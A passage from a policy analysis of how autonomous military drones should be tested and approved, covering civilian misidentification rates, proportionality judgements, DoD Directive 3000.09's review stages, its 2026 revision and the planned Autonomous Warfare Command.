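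This step also depends heavily on how many civilians are nearby. Suppose the program recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a stretch of front where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it would pick out 475 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so about 1 in 100 of its targets would be civilian. On a road into a city where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it would pick out 19 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones. Roughly a third of its targets would be civilian, even though its error rates are the same in both places.

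To bring the share on the city road down to about 1 in 20, the army would need a program that misidentified only 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. By the 3/n rule, to show this with 95 per cent confidence, the program would have to classify about 3,000 civilian vehicles typical of that road without a single mistake. The result would be out of date if the enemy started moving troops in buses.

Dropping a parcel and dropping a bomb require similar calculations, so some of a drone's delivery record is relevant to the attack itself. Cancelling an attack is harder, because a commander may need to do it after the enemy has jammed the link, and the drone then has to recognise for itself that something is wrong. Testers would have to test cancellation many times, both with and without a working link.

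Good results for each function separately would not show whether the functions work together. For example, a drone that flies lower to escape jamming might view vehicles from an angle that the traffic company never used. The army therefore also needs trials of the whole mission, from launch to attack.

### Why proportionality has no commercial record

The law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. If the drone finds an enemy fuel lorry beside a block of flats, whether a strike would be proportionate depends on how many people are probably in the flats, what the warhead would do to the building, and how much the fuel matters to the battle that day.

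Commercial systems already gather some of the kinds of facts that this judgement requires. Waymo's cars have a good record with pedestrians, for instance, so similar software might help to detect people near the lorry. But the weighing itself has no commercial counterpart, because no taxi company has to decide how many bystanders' deaths a journey would justify. There is also no agreed set of right answers to count errors against, because lawyers and commanders can reasonably disagree about the same attack, and the answer can change with the commander's plan.

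A person can make the judgement before launch, and American policy allows for this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "human judgment over the use of force" means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander might decide that any tank in an evacuated valley is worth attacking for the next hour. The drone then has to recognise tanks and attack them only in that valley and within that hour, all of which testers can measure.

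That works as long as the facts stay as the commander assumed. If a family drives back to collect belongings and stops beside a tank, the drone should call off the attack or ask for instructions. A trial could simulate this by launching an unarmed drone, moving civilian vehicles next to its targets, and counting how often it called off the attack or asked for instructions. The trial would measure whether the drone noticed the change, but the commander would still have to judge whether the tank was worth the risk to the family.

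### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy regulates autonomous weapons rather than banning them, mainly through the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This requirement applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through a commercial purchase, and nothing in the directive lets a system's record in civilian use replace the tests.

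The directive also counts failures differently from most civilian records. Its definition includes jamming, decoys, human error and unexpected battlefield situations as well as ordinary malfunctions. By that standard, a drone that an enemy misleads has failed even if every part works.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, in these stages:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
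2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes over from the research under secretary. The three officials check the test results, operator training, a completed legal review and arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.
3. The weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved.

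The third requirement guards directly against careless trust transfer. Under it, approval for attacking tanks in a desert would not automatically cover attacks on lorries in a city. The requirement is also much stricter than the EU's AI Act, whose duty to reassess a changed product does not extend to military use.

Whether the example's drone needs senior review depends on who selects the target. If an operator chooses a particular convoy and the drone only follows and hits it, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous under the directive and is exempt from the review. If the order is to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific target group under the directive. A drone that can do both needs the review. The directive also exempts some other weapons, notably those that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming attacks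 while an operator supervises and can intervene. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, although the law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

Critics have focused on the directive's requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive made clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The US government had argued in 2018 that "appropriate" has to be flexible because the right level varies between weapons and situations. That is reasonable, but it makes the requirement hard to enforce. The directive also sets out how to approve weapons that attack without a human operator in the loop, yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop"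 (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

A more serious gap is that the directive contains no numerical minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It instead requires the research under secretary to oversee setting them. Two sets of reviewers could therefore reach opposite decisions about the drone that misidentifies 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and both would be within the rules.

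It is also hard to know how demanding the reviews are in practice. Before the 2023 revision, no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process, as Michael Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Since then the department has said little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress should know more than the public, because a 2024 law requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of these weapons through 2029.

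The directive covers weapons, so it leaves out targeting aids such as Maven, even though an error in a target list can kill as many people as a faulty missile. The House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### The revision ordered in 2026

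Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It is not clear from public reporting whether it had done so by early December 2026. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be public.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers, which is in tension with its aim of making military AI reliable, robust and controllable. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and it calls for plans for an AI test range if money is available. A good range could shorten testing without weakening it. In a letter to Hegseth, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hasty revision could compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

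The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the existing system into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a June draft that would write the review process into statute and require weapons to record how they selected targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would give the Pentagon something like the civilian reporting that helped chip makers find defects. A secret repository would do little for outside researchers, however.

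The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure weapons work against enemies who adapt. The office lost about half its staff in 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. It may be left with too few people to run the tests, in which case strict rules would have little effect.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom). According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), it is meant to fix a buying system that cannot keep pace with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to submit its choice of commander to the president by 7 January and have the command ready for initial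 operations by 1 October 2027.

The command's powers are still undecided. The Pentagon is seeking authority for it to buy equipment and do other work that normally belongs to the armed services, and a new command of this kind needs Congress's approval. According to the planners' memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. Owen West, who leads the planning, is on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which paid Kodiak to adapt its lorry software for the Army.

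A single command could improve testing. Scattered drone units each discover the same faults. One headquarters could keep a common log of faults, train testers who specialise in deceiving drones, and spread fixes quickly. But a single command could also let the official under the most pressure to field drones decide whether they are ready. The mission Vincent quotes is about speed, scale and cost, and none of the milestones in the article concerns testing.

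The 2023 directive applies to the whole department, so it would cover AutoWarCom. But it makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. If AutoWarCom starts buying its own weapons, a revised directive should give it the same duties but keep the final test outside its control.

### Faster fielding or separate proof

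The case for fielding autonomous weapons sooner usually begins with what adversaries might do. Hall (2017), then a Joint Staff analyst, warned in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that adversaries might ignore limits that the United States accepts. American officials have also said that competitors could compel the United States to develop such weapons. Jamming adds to the pressure, because a drone that depends on a pilot's radio signal may be useless without it. Soldiers may also have to keep carrying out a dangerous mission while testers work on a machine that could replace them.

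Autonomous weapons might also make fewer targeting errors. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated functions can let weapons strike more accurately, with less risk to civilians. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgement and begins with a Ranger platoon's long firefight in Afghanistan, but its title is also a reminder that people can make terrible mistakes.

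Evidence could settle much of the argument about accuracy. The 2018 paper describes what such weapons can do but does not show that a particular weapon does it. To test the drone in the example, the army would have to give soldiers and the drone the same task in the same conditions and count the civilian vehicles each attacked. Average error rates would not be enough, because one misleading paint pattern could fool every copy of the drone at once.

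Separate proof matters especially for weapons because the usual ways of learning from failures are weak. People in a wrongly attacked car can't complain or stop buying as a dissatisfied customer can, and the attack may destroy the evidence. Hall thinks proof also affects whether a weapon is useful at all, because troops will not use one they don't trust to do what it should.

However, testing delays updates. Sofia and colleagues point out that military hardware lasts for decades, while its AI models may need updating within hours. If every update needed a full operational test, the drone would always be fighting with old software. The directive allows some flexibility because it asks for tests tailored to what has changed and for automated tools such as simulation where feasible. The army could keep a fixed set of difficult recordings, test each update on them overnight, and save full trials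 for larger changes.

The army could resolve much of the conflict between speed and proof by first flying the drone unarmed. The drone could fly over the front and record which vehicles it would have attacked, and analysts could check those choices against other intelligence. This would quickly build a record of how it performs against real camouflage and jamming. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so the army could start before any decision to develop a weapon. Analysts would not always learn who was in a vehicle, and the flights would not test the attack itself, but they would still provide much better evidence than traffic monitoring.

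The amount of proof should also depend on the target. A weapon that shoots down small drones over an evacuated base puts few civilians at risk, and soldiers could die if it is delayed, so it is reasonable to accept less evidence for it. Hegseth issued guidance in November to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The same weapon would need much more evidence over an airport. An army should not use the drone on the road into the city, where a third of its targets might be civilian, unless it has been proven on that kind of road.

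### Bad records do not transfer automatically either

People can generalize too far from an AI system's failures, just as they can from its successes. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. For example, a chatbot inventing a quotation is almost no evidence about whether a vehicle-recognition program will mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

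Horowitz and Kahn, who have both worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, make a similar distinction in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They write that a program running on board a weapon needs a narrow, well-defined job, and that it is not yet clear what a large language model would add, but that it would greatly increase the testing needed. Amodei's warning that frontier models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons therefore has little bearing on a small program that only recognises tanks. Horowitz and Kahn also think that Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about different things, because they defined autonomous weapons differently.

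The age of the technology matters too. The United States fielded the Patriot missile system and a rapid-firing ship's gun in the 1980s, and both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than a person could. Their long record, which includes fatal mistakes, is useful evidence about defence against missiles and aircraft. Hall concludes from it that such weapons need safeguards against hitting civilians and friendly forces. The record is much less useful for judging whether a weapon can find a lorry among a thousand other vehicles.

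A failure carries over when the new system shares its cause. A false satellite signal that misleads a consumer drone could mislead a weapon with the same receiver, and two recognition programs that learned from the same photographs may miss the same camouflage. Staff who assumed that Maven would warn them about old intelligence might assume the same of a drone. Testers should find out why the earlier system failed and look for that cause in the new one. If it isn't there, the old failure no longer counts against the drone, but the army still has to show that the drone can tell a bus carrying troops from one carrying commuters.
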